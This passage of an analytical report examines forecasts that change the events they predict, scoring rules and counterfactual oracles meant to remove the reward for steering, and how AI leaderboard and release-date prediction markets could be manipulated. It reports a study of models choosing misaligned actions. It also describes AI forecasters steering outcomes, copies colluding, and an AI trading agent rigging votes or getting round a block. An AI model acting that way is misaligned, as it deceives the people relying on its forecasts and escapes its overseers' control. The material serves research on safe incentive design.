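The added stories of misbehaviour had a modest effect, which did not carry over to the other scenarios. Removing discussion of AI made a larger difference in both groups. This suggests the ordinary text was already doing some harm, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of predictions of misbehaviour. The favourable documents had a much larger effect, which did carry over.

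All four models then received the same further training, which included examples of safe behaviour. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the favourable documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on stories of misbehaviour also chose it less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make it easier for later training to correct bad behaviour. When they added the stories only towards the end of the initial training, some of the harm lasted.

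The models were far smaller than current leading ones, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training and measure how much the results varied by chance. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting in the world.

This kind of self-fulfilling prophecy works through imitation. Initial training scores a model on how well it predicts the next piece of text in existing documents, and the model's later behaviour can't change that score. When someone then tells the model that it is an AI assistant and asks it to choose, it tends to make the choice that its training text makes likely for an AI.

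A forecaster that steers gets a better score because its forecast changed the event. The alignment pretraining result is closer to Merton's bank run, where nobody was rewarded for accuracy. A better scoring rule for forecasts would not prevent that result, but different training text might.

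## Can a scoring rule remove the reward for steering?

A different scoring rule can remove most or all of the reward for steering, but each known proposal works only for certain questions or under conditions that are hard to guarantee. These proposals matter most for systems whose published forecasts affect their training or selection.

### A rule tailored to yes-or-no questions

Under the Brier loss, a misreport of a given size costs the same at every probability, while the temptation to misreport grows as the forecast moves away from 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues designed a rule whose penalties grow as fast as the temptation. In a simplified form, a forecaster who reports *p* receives

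*e*^(*Kp*) × (1/*K* + 1 − *p*)

points if the event happens, and

*e*^(*Kp*) × (1/*K* − *p*)

points if it doesn't. Here *e* is about 2.718, *K* is a number the designer chooses, and a higher score is better. If the forecast influences the event by at most *b*, the best report differs from the true chance it produces by at most *b*/*K*.

For the shaky firm, with *b* at 0.4 and a self-consistent forecast of 60%, a designer who will tolerate an error of 1 percentage point sets *K* at 40. The best report is then 61.7%, which produces a true chance of failure of 60.7%. Under the Brier loss, the best report was 80%, which was 12 points above the true chance it produced. The designer needs to know only a limit on how strongly the lenders react. If they reacted twice as strongly as the designer assumed, the error could reach 2 points.

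The drawback is extremely uneven stakes. With *K* at 40, a misreport that costs one cent when the true chance is 50% costs about $8 when it is two-thirds and about $89,000 when it is 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay a human expert this way, and that an AI system trained on such a rule might forecast much worse near 50% than near two-thirds. Every rule with such a tight guarantee has this problem. In the example, halving the tolerated error would raise the stakes at two-thirds from about 790 times those at 50% to about 620,000 times.

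With three or more outcomes, some error is unavoidable. The proof shows that it is at least roughly 1.3% of the forecast's influence when that influence is small. For an influence of 0.4, this minimum is only about half a percentage point, but the proof doesn't show that any rule comes close to it.

A designer could instead keep an ordinary rule and punish misreports that an audit uncovers. In Chan's model, if the expected penalty equals the squared gap between the report and the honest forecast, the forecaster's best report on the shaky firm falls from 80% to about 63%. Larger penalties bring it closer to 60% but never all the way. Honest reporting becomes the best choice if the forecaster receives a flat fee, whatever happens to the firm, and can lose money only through the audit.

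Such a penalty seems workable for a human expert whose emails an investigator can read, but Chan says it is unclear how to impose one on an AI system. The model also assumes that larger misreports are more likely to be caught, but an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as an accurate one.

### Paying a forecaster for beating a rival

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) proposes giving each forecaster its own score minus the average score of its rivals. Making an event more predictable improves everyone's score, so the subtraction cancels the benefit.

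Suppose two AI systems forecast whether a firm will fail, and a website publishes the average of their forecasts, *p*. The true chance of failure is then

*f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*,

and the only self-consistent forecast is 60%. The table shows what happens if one system changes its report while its rival stays at 60%.

| System's report | True chance | System's Brier loss | Rival's Brier loss | System's disadvantage |
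|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.24000 | 0.24000 | 0 |
| 65% | 61.25% | 0.23875 | 0.23750 | 0.00125 |
| 80% | 65% | 0.25000 | 0.23000 | 0.02000 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30000 | 0.22000 | 0.08000 |

With ordinary scoring, the system would do best by reporting 65%, because its loss falls slightly below 0.24. But the exaggeration helps the rival twice as much, so under Hudson's rule the system does worse by exaggerating.

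In general, if the system moves its report by *d*, the average moves by *d*/2 and the true chance by *d*/4. The system's report is then 3*d*/4 from the true chance, and the rival's is *d*/4 from it. The difference between the squared errors is

(3*d*/4)² − (*d*/4)² = *d*²/2,

which is the system's disadvantage.

The two systems also can't gain by exaggerating together. If both report 100%, their losses are equal and each receives zero. Either could then switch to 60% and finish 0.08 ahead.

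*Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a longer account of the project, considers a different arrangement, in which one forecaster's report is public before the others make theirs. If the first system reported 80% for this firm, the true chance would be 70%, so its rival could report 70% and win. The first system therefore has to choose a forecast that stays right after people read it. The post proves that in any equilibrium, where no forecaster could gain by changing only its own report, all the forecasters give the same self-consistent forecast.

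### Forecasts that guide a decision

Hudson's main theorem is about forecasts that help someone choose between actions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025), the conference version, gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care when a patient's forecast chance of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it.

A single forecaster gets its best score by reporting exactly 70%. The unit then withholds the extra care, 90% of these patients die, and the expected Brier loss is 0.13. Any higher forecast would lead the unit to give the extra care, which would save most of them, but the expected loss would be at least 0.41.

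The unit could ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. The forecaster could then report a 90% chance of death without the care and, falsely, 95% with it. The unit would have no reason to provide the care, so nobody would find out that the 95% was wrong. The forecaster's expected loss would be 0.09, compared with 0.16 if it had told the truth and the unit had provided the care. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can fully solve this problem with one forecaster.

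The lie becomes risky for the forecaster who tells it when there is a rival. Suppose a second forecaster truthfully predicts that 20% of the patients will die if they receive extra care, and the unit relies on whichever forecast its staff would prefer to be true. The unit provides the care, 20% of the patients die, and the liar finishes 0.56 behind the rival.

Hudson considers two or more forecasters whose scores add up to zero, and a decision-maker who relies on the most favourable forecast for each action. He proves that in every equilibrium, the decision-maker chooses the action they would choose if they knew the truth, and all the forecasters report honestly about that action. The forecasters gain nothing by lying about the other actions, but have no incentive to be accurate about them either. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can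 give this guarantee. A developer is therefore unlikely to arrive at one by accident.

If relying on the most favourable forecast seems reckless when two forecasters disagree, a decision-maker whose preferences meet a standard consistency condition can use the average instead. With three or more forecasters, one honest forecaster may be unable to shift the average enough to expose the others. The guarantee then requires that groups of forecasters can coordinate their reports, or that the decision-maker sometimes leaves out one forecaster at random. Coordination helps because all but one of the forecasters could together expose a lie and gain from doing so.

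The decision-maker must also describe the actions in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a diner asks only which restaurant to visit. A forecaster could still influence what the diner orders, perhaps by predicting a disappointing meal so that the diner picks something cheap. More detailed descriptions mean more options, but the number of comparisons needed grows slowly: about 10 are enough for 1,000 options if each comparison rules out half of the remaining options.

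### Competition in a small experiment

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker usually chose the actions that looked best according to the forecasts. Hudson designed the training to reward forecasters for influencing the choice.

Models trained without competition became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker chose, because they steered the choice towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, both kept improving.

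In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer and compared ways of training them out of it. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed more of the steering, and did so faster, than training that only stopped rewarding influence. Competition between identical forecasts did about as well as that training, because it changes the model in nearly the same way.

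A developer whose training already treats outcomes as fixed therefore gains little from exact copies. Competition should be more useful to a developer who selects or rewards whole systems by how well they forecast live events.

### What competition assumes

The theorems assume that all the forecasters know the same things. If the rival in the table knew nothing and always reported 50%, its Brier loss would be 0.25 whatever happened, and subtracting that constant would leave the informed system with its ordinary incentive to steer. The system's best report would be 60%, while an honest report would be about 56.7%. If it reported 60%, the published average would be 55% and the true chance would be 57.5%.

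*Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* suggests using two copies of one model, which would know the same things. For this to work, each copy has to treat the other's forecast as fixed. If a copy instead reasons that the other will always give the same forecast as it does, it expects a score of zero whatever it reports, so the score gives it no reason to be honest. According to the post, ensuring that models reason in the required way is an open problem, and a long search for a rule that works when forecasters have private information was unsuccessful.

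Forecasters whose only goal is to maximize these scores can't gain as a group, because the scores always add up to zero. Systems with other goals could still collude. For example, two copies with the goal of making the firm fail could both report 100%, score zero, and raise its chance of failure to 80%.

Competition can also create a new reason to interfere if forecasters can do more than forecast. A commenter on the post imagines that everyone expects Bob to win the presidency. One forecaster bribes Bob to drop out and predicts that Alice will win. This hurts the rivals' scores, so the briber finishes ahead. Someone who replied conceded the point and added that predictive models can only make predictions by default.

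### Grading only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a "counterfactual oracle", which never earns a reward for an answer that anyone reads. It works as follows:

1. The oracle answers a question without knowing whether anyone will see the answer.
2. Usually, the operators end the session with a reward of zero and then read the answer.
3. Occasionally, a random draw hides the answer permanently. An automatic system waits to see what happens and grades the forecast with a proper scoring rule.

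Only hidden answers affect the oracle's reward, and a hidden answer can't influence lenders or depositors. The oracle therefore does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its forecast. This holds no matter how many outcomes are possible or how strongly readers would react, as long as the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic system.

The drawback is that nobody can use the forecasts that get graded. If the operators hide 1% of the answers, they have to ask 100,000 questions to get 1,000 grades. Hiding more would speed up training but leave readers with fewer forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the operators to hide and grade many answers together, but this doesn't reduce the number they must give up. Operators who ask about an imminent bank failure would have to be willing to leave a correct warning unread.

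FutureWorld's live training avoided this sacrifice because nobody needed to read its forecasts. A system trained that way might behave differently once it detected that people were reading its forecasts. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, any answer might end up hidden, so the same incentive applies to the answers that people read.

The forecast may also be wrong once people have read it. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment with invented companies, a company that would earn 20 without a public forecast earned 26 after the oracle publicly forecast 20. During training, the oracle's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones.

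For warnings, this can be an advantage. In the earlier example, a disaster has a 60% chance if nobody forecasts it, and each point in the forecast lowers that chance by half a point. A counterfactual oracle would report 60%, and publishing that would cut the chance to 30%. Publishing the self-consistent forecast of 40% would cut it only to 40%. Officials could also learn from the higher figure how great the danger is if they do nothing, though not how much danger will remain after they act.

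The method works only for questions that the operators can specify precisely enough for the automatic system to grade the answers. They also can't ask whether a medical treatment will work unless they would try the treatment after the answer is hidden.

The operators also can't ask a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer is hidden. The first oracle might predict that they would, and would then forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. In an emergency, the operators would be under great pressure to break this rule.

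Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits an oracle to a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. This makes it harder for the oracle to hide a harmful message in an answer, but people still read the answers that earn rewards, so the oracle can gain by choosing one that comes true because they read it.

### When the forecaster can act on the event

A scoring rule can also reward an employee for sabotaging a project and then correctly predicting its failure. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, look for payments that give a forecaster no reason to harm the principal, the person or organisation that pays for the forecast. They call such payments principal-aligned.

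Suppose an employee receives $100 minus $100 times the Brier loss for forecasting whether a project will finish on time. If the chance of finishing on time is 40%, an employee who honestly forecasts 40% can expect $76 on average. But the employee can get the full $100 by forecasting 0% and making sure the project is late.

Now suppose the company adds a $100 bonus if the project finishes on time, whatever the employee forecast. Honest reporting is still best, because the forecast doesn't affect the bonus. If the chance of finishing on time is *p*, the honest employee expects

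100 + 100*p*²

dollars. That is $116 at 40%, $100 if the project is certain to be late, and $200 if it is certain to be on time. The employee's pay now rises with the chance of the outcome that the company wants, so sabotage costs the employee money.

Shi and colleagues proved that with *n* forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism can in the worst case cost on the order of *n* times as much as one without this protection. In the example, if 50 employees could each delay the project, the company would have to offer each of them a $100 bonus for finishing on time, or $5,000 in total. Splitting a single $100 bonus among them would leave each with $2, much too little to offset the gain from sabotage unless the company also cut the payments for accuracy. Shi and colleagues found a similar extra cost when the principal's preferences are uncertain or the forecasters can take only certain actions.

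These payments still reward changing the event, but only in ways the principal would welcome, so the principal has to know which outcome is better. A company can usually say it wants its project finished on time. A public exchange has no preference about which company's model should lead a ranking, so it has to rely on other rules.

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, applies a related idea to experts who recommend an action and forecast its results. Hudson explains that this approach rewards the expert in proportion to how well things turn out for the person taking the advice. He objects that people find it hard to specify everything they care about, and that an AI system might change what the person wants or can report.

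The bonus can also backfire if the forecast changes the event. Oesterheld and colleagues note that Shi's work concerns actions that forecasters take after making a prediction, not the influence of the prediction itself. Suppose an AI system forecast the shaky firm's failure, with *b* at 0.4, and received the same $100 for accuracy and a $100 bonus if the firm survived. It would expect $116 from honestly reporting a 60% chance of failure and $128 from reporting 0%. The higher-paying report would tell lenders that the firm was perfectly safe when it had a 36% chance of failing.

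### Choosing between forecasts that would all come true

None of these rules reliably picks the best forecast when several would be self-consistent. For the bank whose depositors react to the newspaper's forecast, the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%.

The tailored rule still favours one end of the range, and which end depends on how the question is worded. The exponential formula gives its highest score to a forecast of about a 90% chance of a run if the question is whether there will be a run, but about a 10% chance if the question is whether the bank will avoid one. A designer could choose the wording that leads to the better outcome, but would have to know in advance which outcome was better. A designer who hadn't noticed that the wording matters might cause a run.

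In Hudson's competition with one report published first, all three forecasts earn zero, so the score gives no reason to prefer any of them. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* acknowledges that the result could still be disastrous, depending on what determines the choice.

If the published figure were the average of two systems' forecasts, only the 10% forecast would survive. If both systems reported 60% and one moved to 70%, the average would be 65% and the true chance of a run about 66%. That is closer to 70% than to 60%, so the system that moved would gain. If both reported 90% and one switched to 20%, the average would be 55% and the true chance about 54%, which is slightly closer to 20% than to 90%, so the system that switched would again gain. Neither system can gain by switching when both report 10%, because one system alone can't raise the average above 60%, the point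 above which depositors make a run more likely than the published figure. The low forecast is better for the bank, but that isn't why it survives. If the middle self-consistent forecast were 40% instead of 60%, only the 90% forecast would survive.

A counterfactual oracle avoids the choice by reporting what the chance of a run would be if nobody read its forecast. If that chance were 20%, the newspaper would publish 20%, and the true chance would then fall to about 16%. The published forecast would be slightly too high, but the oracle would not have picked it for its effect.

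The newspaper could also treat publication as the decision. It could ask competing forecasters what would happen if it published 10% and what would happen if it published 90%, and then choose which to publish. This would leave the choice to people, but the newspaper would be publishing a true forecast partly for its effect on depositors. If depositors found out, they might trust its forecasts less, and 10% might no longer be self-consistent.

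## What can market operators, regulators and AI companies do?

An exchange can protect its contracts by choosing which events to offer, how to measure them and who may trade. It can't use a better scoring rule, because it sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. For contracts on AI rankings, better settlement terms are the easiest protection and have the best evidence. Contracts on a company's own decisions are harder to protect, because an executive can choose the release date however carefully the exchange records it.

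### Which questions should an exchange offer?

Under the Commodity Exchange Act, a US-registered exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". It must also monitor trading and limit positions where necessary. The Act gives no test for "readily". In *Prediction Markets*, a request for comments issued in March 2026, the CFTC asked the public how to judge whether a contract meets this standard.

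In practice, the exchange decides first whether a new contract complies with the law, and it can open the contract for trading one business day after certifying that it does. Exchanges certified about 1,600 event contracts in 2025, up from an average of about five a year from 2006 to 2020, so regulators have little time to examine each one.

CFTC staff applied the manipulation standard to event contracts in an advisory, letter 26-08, on 12 March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *CFTC Issues Notable Prediction Markets Advisory and Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, staff asked exchanges to consider whether some kinds of contract are especially open to manipulation, including those that depend on one person or a small group, such as the officials at a match. Staff also wanted exchanges to name each contract's data sources in its terms and assess how well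 those sources resist manipulation. The advisory creates no new obligations, according to Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Parallel Actions on Prediction Markets*, and it concentrates on sport.

Both points apply to AI. A few executives decide when a model comes out, so a contract on its release date is the kind that worried the staff. Thousands of people vote on Arena, but two published papers describe how to rig its ranking, so an exchange that lists a contract on that ranking should be able to explain why it is hard to rig.

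The Act also provides a less familiar reason not to let executives bet. Event contracts are typically based on what it calls an "excluded commodity", a term that covers events "beyond the control of the parties" to the contract. A release date meets that definition when two outsiders trade, but not when one of the traders sets the date. This seems a better reason to bar the executive from trading than to remove the contract.

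An exchange can also reword a question so that no one person can decide the outcome alone. Suppose a contract pays if at least three of five AI companies release a new model by the end of June. If each of the other four has an independent 50% chance of doing so, the fifth company's decision matters only when exactly two of them do, which happens 37.5% of the time. An executive at the fifth company who bet on the contract would therefore gain, on average, 37.5% as much from forcing a release as with the same bet on that company alone. However, the contract's price is also less informative about any one company.

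Dropping a question means losing its forecast. That loss may be smaller than it seems, because Manifold's prices were poor at predicting whether people would meet their own goals.

A harmless-looking question can also resolve "yes" because of something unacceptable, such as a killing. Kalshi ran a market on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave power, which drew $54 million in trading. When he was killed, Kalshi paid only partial refunds, citing federal laws against profiting from assassination, the National Law Review reported. Before an exchange lists a contract on whether an AI company's chief executive will leave, it should decide what happens to the contract if the executive dies.

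A separate part of the Act lets the CFTC ban contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity if they are contrary to the public interest. The CFTC approved a final rule on this power on 4 December 2026. According to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), a contract now "involves" one of these activities only if an event within the activity determines the payout. The CFTC must still review whether such a contract is contrary to the public interest before banning it. Model releases and rankings are not on the list, so the manipulation standard remains the main legal limit on contracts about them. A contract on whether criminals will hack an AI company would probably qualify for review.

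### Redesigning a leaderboard contract

Polymarket's June contract on the best AI model depended on one reading of Arena's table. A harder contract to manipulate might work like this:

1. The exchange records each company's best Arena score at noon on each of the last 14 days of June, and averages the 14 scores.
2. Two weeks later, Arena recalculates those scores without any votes it has since found to be false.
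3. The exchange also consults two other rankings, at least one of which doesn't use public votes. The contract pays if the company leads at least two of the three.
4. If a company's Arena score rises by more than five points during the 14 days without a new model, the exchange pays nobody until Arena has reviewed the votes.

Averaging has the best evidence behind it, because the signs of manipulation in Polymarket's Bitcoin contract largely disappeared after the switch to a 60-second average. But while the effect of a late Bitcoin trade can fade within seconds, a false vote stays in Arena's total until someone removes it. An attacker who votes before the first reading therefore affects all 14 readings.

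For a company that would otherwise trail by four points throughout, the table shows how many points false votes must add to its score for it to tie on the average.

| When the false votes take effect | Readings affected | Rise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Last day | 1 of 14 | 56 points |
| Last three days | 3 of 14 | 18.7 points |
| Last seven days | 7 of 14 | 8 points |
| Before the first reading | 14 of 14 | 4 points |

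Averaging makes a last-minute attack very difficult. It does not prevent an early attack, but it means the false votes have to stay in the table for two weeks, where Arena can look for them.

Averaging also affects honest results. Suppose the trailing company releases a model that leads by 20 points. The company wins on the average only if the new model is in the table for at least the last three readings. An executive can no longer win the bet with a release on the final day, though moving a release from the 29th to the 28th could now change the outcome. The contract also measures something slightly different, namely who led in late June.

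Delaying payouts by two weeks would address the weakness in Kalshi's contract on the most-streamed song, which paid out too early. For the June AI event, the delay would cost only about $1,600 in interest, assuming a 5% annual rate and the $819,000 of positions open in mid-June. Arena would have to cooperate, and its checks would still miss some false votes.

Adding rankings reduces the effect of an attack on any one of them. If the other two rankings agree 80% of the time, Arena's result matters only in the remaining 20%. An attack that raises a company's chance of leading Arena by 50 percentage points then raises its chance of winning the contract by only 10. If attacking a site with no defences costs an estimated $440, the attacker would need 4,400 contracts to break even, up from 880. But traders who wanted a forecast of Arena's ranking would no longer get one, and a small organisation's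 ranking might be easier for an employee to alter.

The five-point trigger will sometimes catch honest changes, especially for models with few votes. It should therefore delay payment without changing the result. Otherwise a trader could cast suspicious votes for a company to get its win cancelled.

An exchange could also replace the all-or-nothing payment with one that depends on the margin. Suppose a contract on one company paid 50 cents if it tied with a rival, plus 2.5 cents for each point it led by or minus 2.5 cents for each point it trailed by, within limits of zero and $1. Turning a two-point deficit into a two-point lead would then add 10 cents per contract instead of $1. But the price would no longer be a probability, and traders could profit from a small change in the scores even when the race wasn't close.

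Exchanges shouldn't rely on professional market makers to demand such changes. In Dai and colleagues' model of the Bitcoin contract, the possibility of manipulation shifts the settlement price against buyers. The market maker profits from this shift at the expense of ordinary buyers, who can't offset it by moving the price themselves.

### Who may trade, and how much?

A position limit caps how many contracts a manipulator can profit from. Kalshi's accountability level is 25,000 contracts, though this isn't a hard limit. A trader holding that many gains $12,500 on average by raising a company's chance by 50 percentage points. That is far more than the estimated $440 cost of an attack, but far less than the $99,000 it might cost if Arena ignored votes on reused questions.

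The right limit therefore depends on how well Arena protects its votes. To make the $440 attack unprofitable, Kalshi would need a limit below 880 contracts, or $352 at 40 cents each. Few serious forecasters would research a question for a position that small.

Traders can also spread a position over several contracts. A successful attack on a ranking wins all the contracts that settle on it, so a trader with 25,000 in each of four would gain $50,000. In March, the CFTC asked how exchanges should add up positions in similar contracts and whether to allow trading on margin, meaning with borrowed money. Traders currently put up the full amount they could lose. With margin, someone with modest savings could reach the limit, so enforcing it would matter more.

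Limits fail if one person can open ten accounts. A CFTC rule that takes effect on 29 January 2027 will make exchanges collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). This should help investigators link accounts held by the same person, and perhaps link traders to people who control an event. But the data won't show who cast a batch of votes on Arena unless Arena shares its records too. CFTC staff recommend that exchanges consult the league before listing a sports contract and arrange to share data with it. An exchange could make the same arrangement with Arena.

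Both large platforms also ban insiders, and Polymarket's ban extends to people who can shape the outcome. Kalshi's head of enforcement told ABC News (*'Survival is at stake'*, 2026) that the company enforces its bans by searching social media and employment records for links between bettors and events. For election contracts, it compares traders' names with campaign-finance records of salaried staff. He said this had prevented hundreds of cases of insider trading.

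AI companies publish no equivalent list of staff. They could share one confidentially with exchanges, but this would reduce employees' privacy somewhat, and the list would miss friends and relatives who trade on an employee's behalf.

### Does enforcement deter anyone?

Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and said it had passed that number in the first quarter of 2026, ABC News reported in May. It also suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races. The increase in investigations may reflect more trading, more misconduct or more staff looking for it, and the count doesn't show how many offenders escaped notice.

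Polymarket has referred dozens of its traders to the Justice Department, according to Tupikova's *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (2026). Prosecutors accuse Gannon Van Dyke, the soldier in the Maduro case, of turning $33,000 into more than $400,000, and the Google engineer of making more than $1 million. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. A KPMG employee reportedly faces charges over bets on the firm's audit clients (Tupikova, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*, 2026).

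Whether penalties deter people depends on the chance of being caught. George Santos had to pay $106,356 in all, about six times what he made. Someone who stood to make and pay the same amounts would expect to lose money only if the chance of punishment exceeded about 16%. A ban or a prison sentence would lower that threshold. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often exchanges catch offenders, so it is unclear whether current penalties are high enough to deter people.

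The law also has gaps. CFTC enforcement staff describe insider trading as misusing confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, according to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*. An employee who bets on a secret release date fits that description. A company that bets on its own release date probably doesn't, because the information belongs to the company. Polymarket's rule against betting by people who can shape the outcome seems to cover the company's bet better.

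The Act is stricter for government staff. It bars federal employees, members of Congress and judicial officers from trading for personal gain on non-public information from their jobs, or passing it on to help someone else trade. That would cover a federal employee who tested an AI model before its release and then bet on the launch.

### What was still unsettled in December 2026?

The main changes in 2026 came from the CFTC, acting under existing law, though members of Congress threatened a crackdown in May. In February, the CFTC withdrew a 2024 proposal for broad bans. It proposed the public-interest test in June and adopted it in December, to take effect 60 days after official publication. On 3 December, it also proposed restrictions on advertising, undisclosed paid promotion and "risk-free" bonuses, as Gayed reported. These restrictions could protect inexperienced traders, but they wouldn't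 make an outcome harder to manipulate.

States including Nevada and Arizona dispute the CFTC's claim to sole authority over these markets. The agency has proposed writing that claim into its rules, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, is also watching for fraud and insider trading in them. *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026) reports that contracts on company earnings have raised new questions about federal oversight. An AI company's lawyers therefore can't assume that one regulator's rules will cover every bet on the company.

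### What should AI companies tell their staff?

A company could forbid staff to bet on any contract about the company, its competitors or rankings of their models. This is easier to enforce than a ban on betting with confidential information, as the employee whom OpenAI dismissed was accused of doing. The company has to prove that an employee made the trade, but not what the employee knew. The broader ban restricts employees only slightly, since they can still bet on everything else.

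The ban should also apply to people who are not employees. Apple's restriction covers contractors, and the KPMG case suggests that auditors need similar rules. Law firms, cloud suppliers and outside safety testers may also know when a model is due for release.

A company could also keep a dated record of who proposed each release date, who asked to change it and why. Investigators could then compare the record with the time of any suspicious bet. This would help with the hardest case, in which a tester who holds contracts keeps quiet about a fault. The company could also require everyone involved in a release decision to confirm that they have no bet on it.

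None of this lets a company see its employees' trading accounts. It still depends on exchanges, or on colleagues who report what they hear.

### When an AI agent both bets and acts

An AI agent that trades should not be able to influence the events it bets on. Its owner can give it read-only access to websites, a list of permitted contracts and a spending limit, and keep a log of everything it does. Read-only access should preserve most of its forecasting ability. If the owner also needs an agent to send emails or post online, that agent can run on a separate system that can't see the trading agent's positions. These precautions follow from the incentives, but no published trial shows how well they work.

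Suppose an owner gives an AI agent $5,000 and a web browser and tells it to make money on AI contracts. The agent buys contracts on one company, then casts 700 votes for that company's models. The Act prohibits "any person" from "directly or indirectly" using a manipulative or deceptive device in connection with such contracts. Software is not a legal person, so investigators would focus on the people behind it.

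If the owner told the agent to rig the vote, the owner is responsible, because the agent is just a tool. The case is harder if the owner didn't know. The CFTC regulation that implements the prohibition covers reckless as well as intentional conduct, so liability would depend largely on the risks the owner ignored. An owner who had seen the agent cast votes before and left it running would have a weak defence, while one whose agent got round a genuine technical block would have a better one.

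The Act also treats an agent's actions within the scope of its employment as those of its employer. That provision was written for human agents, and whether it covers software is unsettled. The developer is usually less directly involved in the trade than the owner, but could be more exposed to liability if it sold the agent for trading and knew that the agent rigged votes.

Liability would be even harder to establish if one person's agent placed the bet and another person's agent cast the votes. The two owners might not know about each other, and each agent's log would contain a record of only half of the scheme.

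Exchanges could avoid part of this problem if their terms made each account holder responsible for anything their agent does to influence a contract it holds, whatever the account holder intended. The exchange could then withhold the winnings without proving anyone's state of mind. That wouldn't settle who owes compensation to other traders, but it would remove the profit from running an agent without checking what it does.

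### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

The people who know the most about an event can do the most to correct its price. Suppose a contract on a product launch costs 30 cents, and employees who know the launch is imminent push it up to 80. When the launch happens, the price's Brier loss is 0.04 instead of 0.49. The CFTC has asked whether trading by better-informed people has some public benefit, and whether that depends on the event.

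The benefit looks small to me for AI launches. The suspicious bets on OpenAI's browser came in the 40 hours before launch, and few outsiders could have done much with an accurate forecast of a product they would see within two days. An early warning that a model was unsafe would be far more valuable, but a bet is a poor way to give it. The price doesn't show what is wrong, and the person giving the warning profits if the problem persists.

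Insiders also take money from other traders, who may leave, but the effect on liquidity may be modest. In a study of Kalshi that Dai and colleagues describe, Bartlett and O'Hara found only slightly wider gaps between buying and selling prices where market makers faced better-informed traders. The market makers could afford to keep the gaps narrow because other traders systematically bet too much on one side.

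The stronger reason for a ban is that the people who know about an event often also control it. An exchange could try to separate the two groups, for instance by letting employees with no say in a release buy up to 100 contracts under their own names. Each could win less than $100, so they would have little reason to interfere with the release. But their employer would still object to them leaking information through their trades, and such a small profit might not attract much information.

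Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). Critics of bans say insiders may move to anonymous venues. They would be harder to catch there, but they would also need enough people to bet against. Prosecutors identified the soldier and the Google engineer even though Polymarket's wallets are pseudonymous.

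The concern applies to AI contracts because most of the money is already on the platform with pseudonymous wallets. Stricter checks at Kalshi alone would therefore protect only a small part of the market. If Arena got better at rejecting false votes, it would protect every contract that settles on its ranking, wherever people trade it.
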